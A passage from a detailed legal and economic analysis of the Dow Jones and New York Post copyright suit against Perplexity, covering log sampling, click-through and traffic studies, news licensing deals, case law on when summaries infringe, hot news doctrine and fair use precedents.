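|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | about 75,000 |
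| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about 7,500 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | about 250 |

These are limits, not estimates. The publishers could not fairly tell a jury that a clean sample of 10,000 answers shows 75,000 copies a month, nor could Perplexity fairly say that it shows there were none.

A better sample would leave out the many questions unrelated to the two newspapers. Experts could use the logs, which record what the system retrieved, to keep only the answers for which it retrieved something from the Journal or the Post. If, for illustration, these were one answer in a thousand, there would be 250,000 a month. Finding no copying in a sample of 10,000 of them would put the upper limit at about 75 answers with copying a month. The publishers are suing over their own articles, and copies of those articles would mostly appear in this group. Perplexity might still complain that the narrower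 sample makes copying look more common as a share of answers.

Experts may not need a sample to find word-for-word copying, because a computer can compare every logged answer with the 336 works and flag long matching passages. The two sides would have to agree on how many matching words count as a copy and remove the publishers' own tests. Sampling will probably matter most for close paraphrases, which are harder to check because somebody has to read each one next to the original.

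The four things Perplexity is known to record in its logs do not include whether the user went on to open the newspaper's article, or would have opened it if the answer had been shorter. The newspapers can use the logs to establish how often Perplexity copied their articles, but they need other evidence to show how many readers they lost as a result.

### The position in December 2026

The order for the founders' emails came less than two weeks before fact discovery was due to end on 20 July, which left little time to collect and read them and to question Yarats and Ho about them. The parties may have needed more time, but press reports mention no further extension. The last discovery deadline Failla set in February passed on 19 October, according to the schedule that Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported.

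The usual next step is a motion for summary judgment, in which one side asks the judge to decide some or all of the case without a trial because the important facts are not in real dispute. Press coverage up to early December mentions neither such a motion nor a trial date in the Dow Jones case. Court filings often go unreported, so the court may have set a schedule that the press missed.

Britannica's case is on a later timetable, with discovery running until 15 March 2027, and the parties expect a two-week jury trial, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Rochon sets Scheduling Order in Encyclopaedia Britannica v. Perplexity AI* (2025). The scheduling order also records that the two sides have discussed a settlement. If neither case settles, Failla may be the first judge to rule on whether Perplexity's index and answers are fair use. Her ruling would not bind Rochon, but Cave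 has already followed her on discovery.

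## Evidence on lost readers, revenue and licences

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings say that they lose subscribers, advertising revenue and licence fees because of Perplexity. They give no figure for any of these losses in their complaint.

To show lost subscriptions or advertising, the publishers have to show that some people who got answers from Perplexity would otherwise have opened the newspapers' pages or paid for access to them. A lost licence fee depends on what AI companies pay for news, so the publishers could lose one even if every Perplexity user went on to read the original article. Judges consider both kinds of loss when they decide whether copying is fair use.

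The publishers also predict that if other companies did what Perplexity does, fewer people would pay to get past the Journal's paywall and advertisers would leave. They may be right, but the prediction is about a whole industry, and most of the evidence for it comes from products other than Perplexity.

### What Perplexity has said about links and sources

In August 2024, Perplexity explained its slogan "Skip the Links" on its website by promising "a single, comprehensive answer that summarizes everything you need to know". According to a complaint Encyclopaedia Britannica filed in September 2025, Perplexity appeared to have removed the slogan from its promotional material by then. Steve Kramarsky, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that Perplexity dropped it after Dow Jones sued. In December 2025, The New York Times found a Perplexity help page that still offered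 information "without the extra steps and clicks".

Perplexity could argue that "the links" meant a search engine's results page, not the sources cited in its own answers. A person can skip Google's list and still open an article that Perplexity cites. The explanation beside the slogan makes that reading harder to accept, since a reader has little reason to open a cited article if the answer already contains everything they need to know.

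The publishers also quote Perplexity's executives about its need for other people's writing. Srinivas said in June 2024 that Perplexity "would be useless" if nobody published anything new on the web. He had earlier called the content of major news publications "generally more reliable than Substack posts". Yarats, the chief technology officer, said that if people stopped producing content it was "probably not good for anybody", and that Perplexity would probably have to work with the people who produce it. These remarks show that the company valued professional journalism and understood that somebody has to pay for it, but the executives didn't identify any article Perplexity copied or any reader it took.

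Interviewers asked Srinivas about lost traffic at least twice in early 2024, and both times he talked about citations. At an Indian Institute of Technology Madras event he said, "we are at least attributing every part of the answer". When CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin asked what would happen if nobody went back to the original website, he replied in part that "we always cite our sources". He has also compared Perplexity's citations to those in academic papers, whose authors feel proud when others cite them. The comparison doesn't suit newspapers very well, because they earn nothing from a citation that nobody follows, whereas a university pays its researchers whether or not anyone opens their papers.

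In court, Perplexity says that it helps people discover content and directs them to the original. In its April 2026 brief against the Times and the Tribune, it wrote that users "are free to click through and read the underlying sources". Dow Jones and NYP Holdings think citations make users less likely to do so. They point out that Perplexity advertises its citations as a sign of reliability, and they believe that people who trust an answer feel less need to check it.

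The slogan is good evidence of Perplexity's purpose, because it shows what the company thought would attract customers, but it is poor evidence of the effect on newspapers. A company can try to replace visits to newspapers and largely fail, or sincerely hope to send readers to them and still keep nearly all of those readers. The dispute over citations is about what users do, and traffic data can partly resolve it.

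### How often people open the sources

The publishers say they have detected "virtually no click-through traffic" from Perplexity's citations, but they don't give the number of visits or the period they cover. They also don't know how many of Perplexity's answers, then about 250 million a month, cited the Journal or the Post, so nobody can calculate a click-through rate.

Perplexity cites so many sources that even an ordinary click-through rate could look like "virtually no" traffic to one newspaper. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), a comparison of AI search products, found that Perplexity cited between 13 and 18 sources per answer on average across five kinds of demanding question, compared with between three and nine for ChatGPT. About 16% of Perplexity's citations went to news media, and the Journal's website was among the frequently cited sites.

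Suppose that 250,000 answers a month, or one in a thousand, cite the Journal as one of 15 sources. If 1% of the people who get those answers open one source, chosen at random, the Journal would receive about 170 visits a month. A large newspaper could easily overlook that number in its traffic reports. The publishers may also have counted too few visits, because some arrive without a label showing where they came from.

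The figures that publishers cite most often come from TollBit, which measures traffic on its customers' sites. TollBit helps websites charge AI companies for access, so it benefits if publishers are worried. Its *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that in the second quarter of 2025 AI applications had a click-through rate below 1%, against an average of 8.6% for the top ten positions in Google's ordinary results, and that Google sent 831 visitors for every one from an AI application. The AI rate then fell from 0.8% to 0.27% by the end of the year, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

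The Times has used an earlier TollBit figure against Perplexity, that AI search engines send about 96% less traffic than ordinary search. That figure seems to be for AI chatbots instead. Search Engine Land's *As AI scraping surges, AI search traffic fails to follow* gives TollBit's rates for late 2024 as 8.63% for Google, 0.74% for AI search engines and 0.33% for AI chatbots. The chatbot rate is 96% lower than Google's, while the rate for AI search engines, the category that fits Perplexity better, is 91% lower. That gap is still very large, so the correction weakens the Times's argument only slightly.

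A more serious difficulty is that TollBit seems to count pages fetched rather than questions asked. It says that AI applications fetch 135 pages in real time for every visitor they send. That is 0.74%, which suggests that its click-through rate is roughly visitors per page fetched. But an answer engine may fetch many pages for one question. If it fetched 15, there would be one visitor for every nine questions, or about 11%. The true figure for Perplexity could be well above or below 11%, but a rate under 1% per page doesn't mean that fewer than 1% of users open a source.

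Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used records from the measurement company Comscore to follow American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. They found at least one visit to an outside website for 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside website over the ten months. The gap is partly because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting a letter. Perplexity's users mostly look things up, so they might open sources more often than ChatGPT's users do.

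Neither TollBit's averages nor the Comscore study gives a rate for Perplexity alone. TollBit's averages probably describe ChatGPT better than any other tool, since Digiday reports an estimate that ChatGPT accounts for about 87% of the visits AI tools send to websites in ten industries. Perplexity could publish its own rate if it records clicks on its citations, and the newspapers could publish the number of visits they receive from Perplexity. A reliable rate requires both the number of answers that cited each newspaper and the number of visits that followed.

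### Whether those people would have visited anyway

A low click-through rate shows that Perplexity sends newspapers few readers in return for their articles, but not that its users would have visited the newspapers' sites without it. Someone who asks when baseball's trade deadline falls, for example, may never have intended to read a column about the Mets.

The best evidence on this point concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries Google now places above many search results. They resemble Perplexity's answers but appear on a page that still lists ordinary links.

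*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) is a Pew Research Center study of a month of browsing by 900 American adults. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% produced an AI summary. On result pages with a summary, participants clicked on a source cited in it in only 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a summary.

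The researchers could not conclude that the summaries caused the difference. Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and for questions, and people may click less after such searches even without a summary. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for the form of the query and each user's habits, but they could not adjust for everything. They collected the result pages in April, after the participants had made their searches, so some pages may have changed.

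Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by running a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a Chrome extension. For two weeks, 396 of them used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

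On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries the extension had hidden, a reduction of about 38%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. The summaries also didn't lead people to search more often, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. In a later account of the research, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and added that links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks.

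This is strong evidence that an AI answer can replace visits. It also suggests that many visits still happen, since most clicks remained when a summary appeared. The publishers would have an easier case if people who read an answer almost never opened anything else.

A third group in the experiment used a product more like Perplexity. The extension sent these 295 people to Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. They averaged 0.36 outside clicks per conversation, against 0.52 per search for people using Google normally. But many disliked AI Mode enough to remove the extension or find a way round it. Those who stayed may therefore not be typical, and Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory. About 30% of the conversations led to at least one outside click, far above the rates below 1% in TollBit's reports, though the different units probably explain much of the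 gap.

Perplexity can object that none of this measures its own effect. The experiment compared Google with a summary and Google without one. Without Perplexity, some of its users would have asked ChatGPT, and some would have seen a summary on Google rather than a plain list of links. Google produced summaries for about 42% of searches in the experiment, so the alternative to Perplexity now sends newspapers fewer readers than it once did. A newspaper might therefore have lost a visit because somebody used Perplexity in 2023, but for the same question in 2026 it might have lost that visit anyway.

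This objection is sound when estimating the loss, but it would be odd for Perplexity to escape responsibility entirely just because its competitors also keep readers. The publishers could reply that ChatGPT has a licence from News Corp, so a user who moved from ChatGPT to Perplexity would have left a company that pays the publishers for one that doesn't.

Industry-wide figures are even harder to connect to Perplexity. TollBit saw human visits to its customers' sites fall by 9.4% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The Media Leader reports that revenue at digital publishers in the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, fell by 4.6% in the first quarter of 2026, which the association blamed on the decline in visits from search. But Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views at publishers worldwide fell by only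 6% between 2024 and 2025, and attributes the fall to ordinary causes such as the lack of a major election. It also says that larger publishers have partly replaced search traffic with other visits. Most of the change in search traffic comes from Google, because Google sends so many more readers than any AI company.

### What 1,000 answers might cost a newspaper

A small calculation shows which unknown numbers matter most. Take 1,000 Perplexity answers that draw on one newspaper article. The publisher's loss is

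1,000 × (*p* − *c*) × *v*

where *p* is the share of users who would have opened the article if Perplexity had not answered them, *c* is the share who open it after reading the answer, and *v* is what the publisher earns from an average visit.

If *c* is 1%, the answers send the newspaper ten visits. Suppose also that a subscription brings in $200, leaving advertising aside. If one visitor in 4,000 subscribes because of the visit, the average value of a visit, *v*, is 5 cents. If one in 400 does, it is 50 cents. These values are illustrations, and the publishers have not disclosed their own.

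| Users who would otherwise have opened the article | Net visits lost | Loss at 5 cents a visit | Loss at 50 cents a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | 40 | $2 | $20 |
| 50% | 490 | $24.50 | $245 |

In the first row, Perplexity sends the newspaper as many readers as it takes. If *p* were lower, the newspaper would gain readers. *p* could be that low for a general question, where the user had no particular newspaper in mind and found the article only because Perplexity cited it.

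The last row is more plausible for someone who already knows about an article and asks Perplexity for its contents, as the publishers' testers did with the Mets column. A real reader who makes that request probably wanted to read the article. But such requests may be rare, and a user without a subscription might have left at the Journal's paywall rather than pay, in which case the loss would be small.

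Perplexity might also hurt the Journal in a way that visit counts don't measure. A subscriber who gets enough business news from Perplexity may cancel without ever clicking on a citation or avoiding a particular article. The publishers could look for this by asking people why they cancelled and checking whether heavy Perplexity users cancel more often than similar readers who don't use it. Neither method is perfect, because people who have already lost interest in the Journal may be the ones who take up Perplexity.

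At the 250,000 answers a month assumed earlier for the Journal, the highest figure in the table would come to about $61,000 a month, or $735,000 a year. The result for a 5% share and 5 cents a visit would be $6,000 a year. On these assumptions, lost visits alone would not cost a company the size of Dow Jones much money. But the real loss could be many times larger, because Perplexity has grown since 2024 and may cite the Journal far more often than in one answer in a thousand.

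### What AI companies pay for news

The publishers' claim about licences may be worth more. They allege in their complaint that a market already exists for licensing content for use in retrieval indexes. Since the case is not about training, the price of training data would be weak evidence of what Perplexity should have paid.

The publishers' main example of a licensing deal is News Corp's May 2024 agreement with OpenAI. They say that it lets OpenAI's users see their content quoted or summarised, which is close to what Perplexity does. They don't state the price, but The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years in cash and credits for using OpenAI's technology.

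That averages $50 million a year, almost 70 times the highest yearly figure in the calculation above. The difference does not measure the fee that Perplexity avoided, because the OpenAI deal covers News Corp titles besides the Journal and the Post, and ChatGPT has a much larger audience than Perplexity. The price may also include payment for permission to train models and for an assurance that News Corp would not sue. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the money pays for showing news in answers.

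The agreement shows that a major AI company was willing to pay these publishers for a package that included this use. Perplexity can't easily argue that no such licence was available, because the publishers offered to discuss one with it in July 2024.

OpenAI had signed almost 40 deals with publishers by mid-2025, according to TollBit. Early that year, sites with AI licensing deals had a click-through rate of 8.8% from AI tools, about as high as an ordinary Google result, but the rate had fallen to 1.33% by the end of the year, Digiday reports. When the decline began, TollBit suggested that OpenAI was spreading the prominent positions among more partners. A publisher that accepted a lower fee because it expected visitors may therefore have made a poor bargain.

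TollBit's data on crawlers suggest that demand is moving towards retrieval. On national news sites in the second quarter of 2025, bots fetched almost five pages to answer users' questions for every page they collected for training. By the fourth quarter, training crawls across TollBit's customers' sites had fallen by about 15%, while fetching for answers had risen by about a third. This fits the publishers' argument that fresh news is most valuable to companies that answer questions about it, but evidence of demand doesn't establish a price. TollBit also reports a steep rise in the number of bots that reach its paywall and receive a request for payment, but those bots haven't necessarily paid.

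### Perplexity's own offers to publishers

Perplexity announced its Publishers' Program, which set out its own terms for using news in answers, on 30 July 2024. It promised publishers a share of the revenue from advertisements it planned to start showing. The publishers complain that it did not specify the share. According to TollBit, Perplexity had signed about 20 publishers by mid-2025, roughly half as many as OpenAI. Fortune (2025), itself a partner, lists Le Monde and the Los Angeles Times among the others and says that Perplexity also promised partners access to its tools for businesses.

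In August 2025, Perplexity made a second offer, Comet Plus, a subscription linked to its web browser, Comet. It set aside $42.5 million for publishers and said they would receive 80% of the subscription revenue. Publishers earn money when Comet sends readers to their articles, when the articles appear in search queries, and when Perplexity's assistant uses them to help with a task.

The last two conditions are useful to Dow Jones and NYP Holdings because under them Perplexity pays for the use of an article even if the user never visits the newspaper's website. These payments are the closest thing to a price for retrieval in the public evidence, because they don't cover training and they come from the company that the publishers are suing. Bloomberg Government notes that the Times, the Tribune and CNN have all pointed to the Publishers' Program in their own complaints.

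Perplexity can respond that a company may pay its suppliers to keep good relations without owing them anything. Fortune describes its partnerships with publishers as an attempt to ease their concerns, and Perplexity has an interest in avoiding more lawsuits. Voluntary payments are weak evidence that the law required them, but they are better evidence that paying is practical, which would make it hard for Perplexity to argue that an answer engine can't operate if it has to pay for news.

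The amounts are small compared with News Corp's reported $250 million agreement with OpenAI. If 20 publishers divided the $42.5 million equally, each would get about $2.1 million in total. A share of revenue also leaves much of the risk with the publishers, since 80% of subscription income is worth little if few people subscribe. News Corp already had the OpenAI agreement when Perplexity offered it information about sharing advertising revenue, so it had good commercial reasons to want a fixed fee instead.

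## When a summary of a news article infringes

A Perplexity answer can draw readers away from a newspaper without infringing its copyright, because copyright protects only the newspaper's expression. Most of the answers paraphrase their sources, so the scope of the second count depends on when a paraphrase copies expression as well as facts.

Copyright does not protect facts, but it can protect the way a reporter selects, orders and words them. Perplexity's reply to CNN's suit, "You can't copyright facts" (reported by Bloomberg Government), is therefore correct but incomplete.

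To win a claim over a paraphrase, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings must prove that Perplexity actually copied from the article and that its answer is substantially similar to the protected part of the article. Judges usually test similarity by asking whether an ordinary reader would overlook the differences and conclude that one text came from the other. When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, as news does, they apply a "more discerning" version of this test and leave the facts out of the comparison.

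### The Comline abstracts

In 1999, the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Failla, considered when a summary of a news article infringes. The opinion, reproduced in Syfert's *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Bus. Data, Inc*, concerned Comline, a business somewhat like an answer engine except that people did the work. They gathered news articles, translated and condensed them into English "abstracts", and Comline sold the abstracts. It published about 17,000 in 1997, roughly a third of them from the newspapers of the Japanese publisher Nikkei. Each took about 36 minutes to produce.

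Nikkei sued over 22 abstracts. Comline admitted working directly from the articles but argued that it had taken only facts. The trial judge found infringement, and the appeals court made its own comparison and agreed on 20 of the 22.

Those 20 abstracts followed the Nikkei articles sentence by sentence and in the same order, only occasionally merging two sentences, splitting one or moving a fact. On average, they used about two-thirds of the protectable material. Comline lost even though the articles were in Japanese and its abstracts in English, so replacing every word does not avoid infringement if the sentences keep their content and order.

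The two abstracts that did not infringe were cleared for different reasons. Exhibit 12E used nearly all the facts in its source but arranged and worded them differently. Exhibit 21E kept the structure of what it copied but covered only the first paragraph of a six-paragraph article, about 20% of the material. The judges called Exhibit 21E "a close call" and refused to make 20% a general rule. They said a plaintiff must show more copying when the original is full of unprotected facts than when it is wholly original.

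The judges relied on their court's 1977 decision in *Wainwright Securities v. Wall Street Transcript*, about a newspaper that summarised analysts' reports on companies. There the court listed what copyright protects in factual writing: the author's wording, analysis, way of organising the facts, and "the emphasis he gives to particular developments". Emphasis is the hardest of these to apply, because two competent reporters will often emphasise the same parts of an event.

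Comline also argued that 20 articles were a trivial share of the 90,000 Nikkei published each year. The court answered that copyright protects each article separately. Perplexity therefore can't excuse an infringing summary by pointing to millions of harmless answers. The rule also means the publishers must compare each answer with the article it came from.

One part of the decision helps Perplexity on the third count. The appeals court reversed the finding that Comline infringed Nikkei's trademark by naming Nikkei as the source in a reference line. An accurate citation is likely to be safe for the same reason, but the case did not involve invented text.

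Each Comline abstract came from a single article, while a typical Perplexity answer draws on several sources, often a dozen or more. Mixing sources makes the answer less likely to follow the order of any one article and reduces how much it takes from each. Perplexity's answers most resemble Comline's abstracts when the user asks about one particular story.

### How New York judges have treated AI summaries

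OpenAI won the first of these disputes in April 2025. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes the magazine Mother Jones, had complained about ChatGPT's and Microsoft Copilot's summaries of its articles. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Stein found that the summaries were detailed, but that most were written as bullet points and they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Using the Second Circuit's description of Exhibit 12E, he held that they were not substantially similar "as a matter of law", meaning that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. He dismissed the claim with prejudice, so the Center can't plead it again in that court.

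This is the best decision Perplexity can cite on summaries. It shows that a judge can reject a claim over a detailed news summary before either side has gathered evidence.

Seven months later, in the suit by Condé Nast, Forbes and other publishers against Cohere, Judge McMahon reached the opposite conclusion. The publishers had attached 75 answers from Cohere's model, Command, to their complaint. They described 50 as verbatim copies and the other 25 as a mixture of verbatim copying and close paraphrase, which they called "substitutive summaries". According to News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*, Cohere challenged only the part of the direct copyright claim about the summaries, not the parts about training or about crawling websites to answer questions.

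Cohere also quoted the passage about Exhibit 12E, saying that Command put facts into "new and original sentences". McMahon disagreed, holding that the publishers had adequately alleged similarity in both quantity and quality. She pointed to answers that contained whole paragraphs copied from the articles. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) calls Cohere's argument "almost frivolous" given those examples and suggests that Cohere may have had less literal answers in mind.

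McMahon's ruling in the Cohere case is narrower than it first appears. Loeb & Loeb accurately describe it as allowing a claim over substitutive summaries, but copied paragraphs would be a problem for Cohere whether or not they were called summaries. McMahon did not have to decide whether a summary written entirely in new words can infringe.

The publishers' brief, *Memo of Law in Opp. to Motion to Dismiss* (2025), shows how much the 25 summaries varied. In one, 140 of the answer's 201 words (70%) were copied or paraphrased from a 307-word article. Those 140 words are equal to 46% of the article's length, and the answer would be difficult to defend as a list of facts.

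It is less clear whether a summary of an Oregonian story about political expression in Portland's schools infringes. The publishers say that the summary follows the article's order, from a new rule to its origins and then to the teachers' union's reaction, and that it repeats phrases such as "approved curriculum". They call this structure neither chronological nor obvious. They may be right, but many reporters would start with the new rule and then explain where it came from, and "approved curriculum" is the ordinary term.

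In a third example, from the Toronto Star, Cohere said that only 19.9% of the article was copied or paraphrased, almost exactly the share in Exhibit 21E. The publishers replied that judges have found infringement at 3%. But that figure comes from a 1987 case about a biographer who borrowed from another writer's books on Stravinsky, and under *Nihon Keizai*, infringement requires more copying when the original is mostly facts.

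The publishers distinguished the Mother Jones decision by saying that it concerned only three examples, all numbered lists of key points with no close paraphrase. The distinction is fair, and it makes the two rulings compatible, because Stein dealt with summaries that reorganised the facts and McMahon with summaries that kept much of the text.

McMahon also let the publishers pursue Cohere for copying by its users. She accepted queries by the publishers' investigators as sufficient support at that stage, and applied a standard under which a company can be liable if it had reason to know of the infringement. The Supreme Court's *Cox* decision has since removed that basis for liability. She also relied on Cohere's advertising of Command as a way to get the latest news, which fits better with *Cox* because it concerns encouragement.

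### Novels and the Ziff Davis ruling

In October 2025 Judge Stein let authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of their books. He held that a reasonable jury could find the summaries substantially similar to the originals, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The examples he reproduced summarised novels by George R.R. Martin. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that he found one conveyed the feel of the original "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes". In a footnote, he distinguished these summaries from the Mother Jones summaries.

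News publishers would be unwise to rely on this ruling. A summary that recounts Martin's plot and characters takes something he created, but a reporter who describes a strike did not create the strike. A summary of a novel can therefore infringe its copyright when an equally detailed summary of a news story would not.

The Ziff Davis decision of 15 December 2025 also leaves open when a summary infringes. Ziff Davis alleged that ChatGPT had produced close paraphrases of its articles as well as verbatim copies. But OpenAI did not ask the court to dismiss the claim that its outputs directly infringed, so Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, had no reason to compare any summary with its source.

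Stein did decide a related point about evidence. OpenAI argued that only Ziff Davis's lawyers and experts had obtained the copies. Stein replied that if they could get ChatGPT to produce such text, other people had plausibly received it too. He was considering a claim about the removal of copyright notices and similar information from the copies, but Dow Jones could use the same reasoning to defend its test queries, at least until the evidence has been gathered.

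These judges all ruled on motions to dismiss. *Nihon Keizai* is an appeals court decision that followed a trial, so Failla must follow it but not the other rulings. Press reports on the suits against Perplexity show no 2026 decision on whether its summaries are substantially similar to the articles.

### One news paragraph and three versions of it

An invented example makes the distinctions easier to see. Suppose a newspaper prints this:

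> The ferry that took Port Ellery residents to work for 41 years made its last crossing on Friday with nine passengers and a broken coffee machine. Harbour officials blame the new bridge, which opened in March and has taken four in five of the ferry's riders. Captain Rosa Lind has never driven across the bridge and said she would not start now. The town still owes $2.3 million for the new engines it put in the ferry last year.

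An answer engine could report the bare facts:

> Port Ellery bought new engines for its ferry last year and still owes $2.3 million for them. A bridge opened there in March, and the ferry lost 80% of its passengers. The service, which had run for 41 years, ended on Friday.

It could write a summary that keeps the reporter's order and emphasis:

> Port Ellery's ferry ended 41 years of service on Friday with an almost empty boat. Most passengers had switched to a bridge that opened in March. The captain has always avoided the bridge and plans to keep doing so. The town has yet to pay off $2.3 million for engines it installed a year ago.

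Or it could paraphrase closely:

> The ferry that took Port Ellery's residents to work for 41 years made its final crossing on Friday, carrying nine passengers and a broken coffee machine. Harbour officials blame the new bridge, which opened in March and took four-fifths of the ferry's riders. Captain Rosa Lind, who has never driven over the bridge, said she wouldn't start now. The town still owes $2.3 million for the ferry's new engines, installed last year.

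The close paraphrase is the most likely to infringe. It keeps the article's sentences in the same order, swaps in a few synonyms, and repeats the reporter's small joke of listing a broken coffee machine beside the passengers. Readers don't need that detail to learn that the ferry has closed. A Comline abstract this similar to its source would have infringed.

The bare-facts summary should be safe. Like Exhibit 12E, it includes nearly all the important information, but it presents the facts in date order, which is the most obvious order and one that nobody owns. It also leaves out the reporter's tone.

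Lawyers could disagree about whether the middle version infringes. Its wording is new, but it begins with the nearly empty boat, includes the captain's attitude to the bridge and ends with the debt, which the reporter put last for effect. Those choices count under *Wainwright*. Perplexity would reply that event, cause, reaction and cost is a standard order for a short news story, and for a paragraph this short it would probably have the stronger argument. An identical sequence would look much more like copying in a 2,000-word investigation, where the reporter had far more choices to make.

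The bare facts could also draw as many readers away from the newspaper as the close paraphrase, since either would satisfy somebody who only wants to know whether the ferry still runs. The word "substitutive" in the Cohere complaint describes that effect, but the effect is not part of the test for substantial similarity. Lost readers matter when a judge considers fair use, which is necessary only if the answer has copied protected expression.

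Perplexity could reduce its legal exposure by instructing its models to rearrange what they retrieve and drop the reporter's phrasing, so that more of its answers resemble the bare facts. That would weaken the publishers' second count, and they might be no better off commercially. It would not affect the first count, which covers the copies in the index.

### Where the publishers' examples fall

The Mets column needs no such analysis because Perplexity reproduced all of it. The detailed summary of the front-page Journal article probably belongs with the middle version, though it may be somewhat less likely to infringe. Its detail alone proves little, since Exhibit 12E was detailed too.

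The mostly false quotes that Perplexity supplied after the summary weaken the publishers' claim that the summary infringes. If the system invented the quotes because it lacked the article's full text, it is unlikely to have followed the article sentence by sentence in the summary. A judge or jury can check whether it did by comparing the summary's order and phrasing with the article's.

Perplexity's answer about the Post's August article copied 139 words from its opening, which may not be enough to infringe. Exhibit 21E also took only the opening of its source, 20% of the text, and did not infringe. The copied share would be the same here if the Post's article ran to about 700 words. Perplexity could cite this comparison, but it offers weak support. The Second Circuit thought Exhibit 21E a close call even though it was a translation, and said that the amount of copying required for infringement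 can depend on whether the copier quotes or paraphrases. Copying the Post's exact words takes its expression more obviously than a translation does.

### Why the publishers do not sue over the news itself

A newspaper may spend months finding a fact that a competitor can repeat within minutes. The Supreme Court gave news organisations some protection against such copying in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), when it ruled that a news agency competed unfairly by taking another agency's fresh stories and selling them to its own customers. Lawyers call this the "hot news" doctrine, and what remains of it is state law.

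Very little of the "hot news" misappropriation claim remains in New York, because the federal Copyright Act overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 1997 the Second Circuit left a narrow exception, for which a plaintiff must show at least that the facts lose their value quickly, that the defendant is free-riding, and that this threatens the existence of the plaintiff's product.

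The court narrowed the exception further in *Barclays Capital v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011). The subscription site obtained investment banks' stock recommendations and published them, often before the market opened. The banks wanted their clients to see the recommendations first, because clients tended to trade through the bank that had advised them. The trial judge ruled for the banks, but the appeals court reversed. It reasoned that the site was not free-riding, because it collected the recommendations and credited each one to the bank that made it instead of selling them as its own.

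The site did lose on copyright, for copying key passages from 17 of the banks' reports word for word, and it did not appeal that part of the ruling. It had to stop copying the text of the reports but could still tell subscribers that Morgan Stanley had upgraded a stock.

*Barclays* makes hot news claims against answer engines harder to win, because citing a source comes close to defeating such a claim, although it does not excuse copyright infringement. Perplexity routinely cites sources in its answers. In April 2025 Stein applied *Barclays* to dismiss hot news claims by The New York Times, the New York Daily News and other papers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Many of the newspapers' prompts had named the article, so nobody could have thought that the news was OpenAI's own. In another group of examples, the newspapers had not alleged that ChatGPT reproduced the articles while they were still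 fresh.

Dow Jones has not brought a hot news claim against Perplexity, though it knows this law well, having filed a brief in *Barclays* as an outside party. In such a claim, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings could have a stronger argument on freshness, since Perplexity updates its index continuously. They would still have to overcome the fact that Perplexity cites its sources. They would also have to show that Perplexity threatens the existence of The Wall Street Journal, which would be hard to prove because the newspaper has paying readers and a licence deal with OpenAI.

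## How fair use applies to the index and the answers

Perplexity pleads fair use in its answer to the operative complaint. According to Bloomberg Government, Perplexity wrote there that "compiling copyrighted content to create a searchable database" has long counted as fair use. It has also argued in court that nobody can own facts or ideas, and that the law "has always allowed providers of search technology to index the web".

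The statements about search are a defense of the index. The statement about facts is a defense of the answers, but it isn't really a fair use argument, because an answer that takes only facts doesn't infringe copyright.

The two News Corp companies said in their original complaint that the index copies infringe "without even a colorable fair use", meaning the defence isn't arguable. That goes too far, since the Second Circuit approved a huge index of complete books in 2015. But Perplexity has the burden of proof on fair use, including on whether its copying harms the publishers' market.

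The Second Circuit decided three of the cases with facts closest to this one, *Authors Guild v. Google*, *Fox News v. TVEyes* and *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, and those decisions bind Judge Failla. Judge Denise Cote of Failla's court decided a fourth, *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, which Failla may follow but doesn't have to.

| Decision | What the service copied | What its users got | Fair use? |
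|---|---|---|---|
| *Meltwater* (2013) | News articles on the web | Paid reports with headlines and excerpts | No |
| *Google* (2015) | More than 20 million library books | Search results with a few short snippets | Yes |
| *TVEyes* (2018) | Broadcasts on more than 1,400 channels | Searchable clips of up to ten minutes, for $500 a month | No, for the clips |
| *Hachette* (2024) | Printed books | Free loans of complete digital copies | No |

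These services only gave people all or part of the original, whereas Perplexity's usual answer is new prose, so every comparison with them is imperfect.

### Whether Perplexity has a different purpose

The first factor favours a copier whose purpose differs from the author's. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a commercial copy with much the same purpose as the original needs some other justification. It also told judges to examine each use separately, because the same copying can be fair for one purpose but not another.

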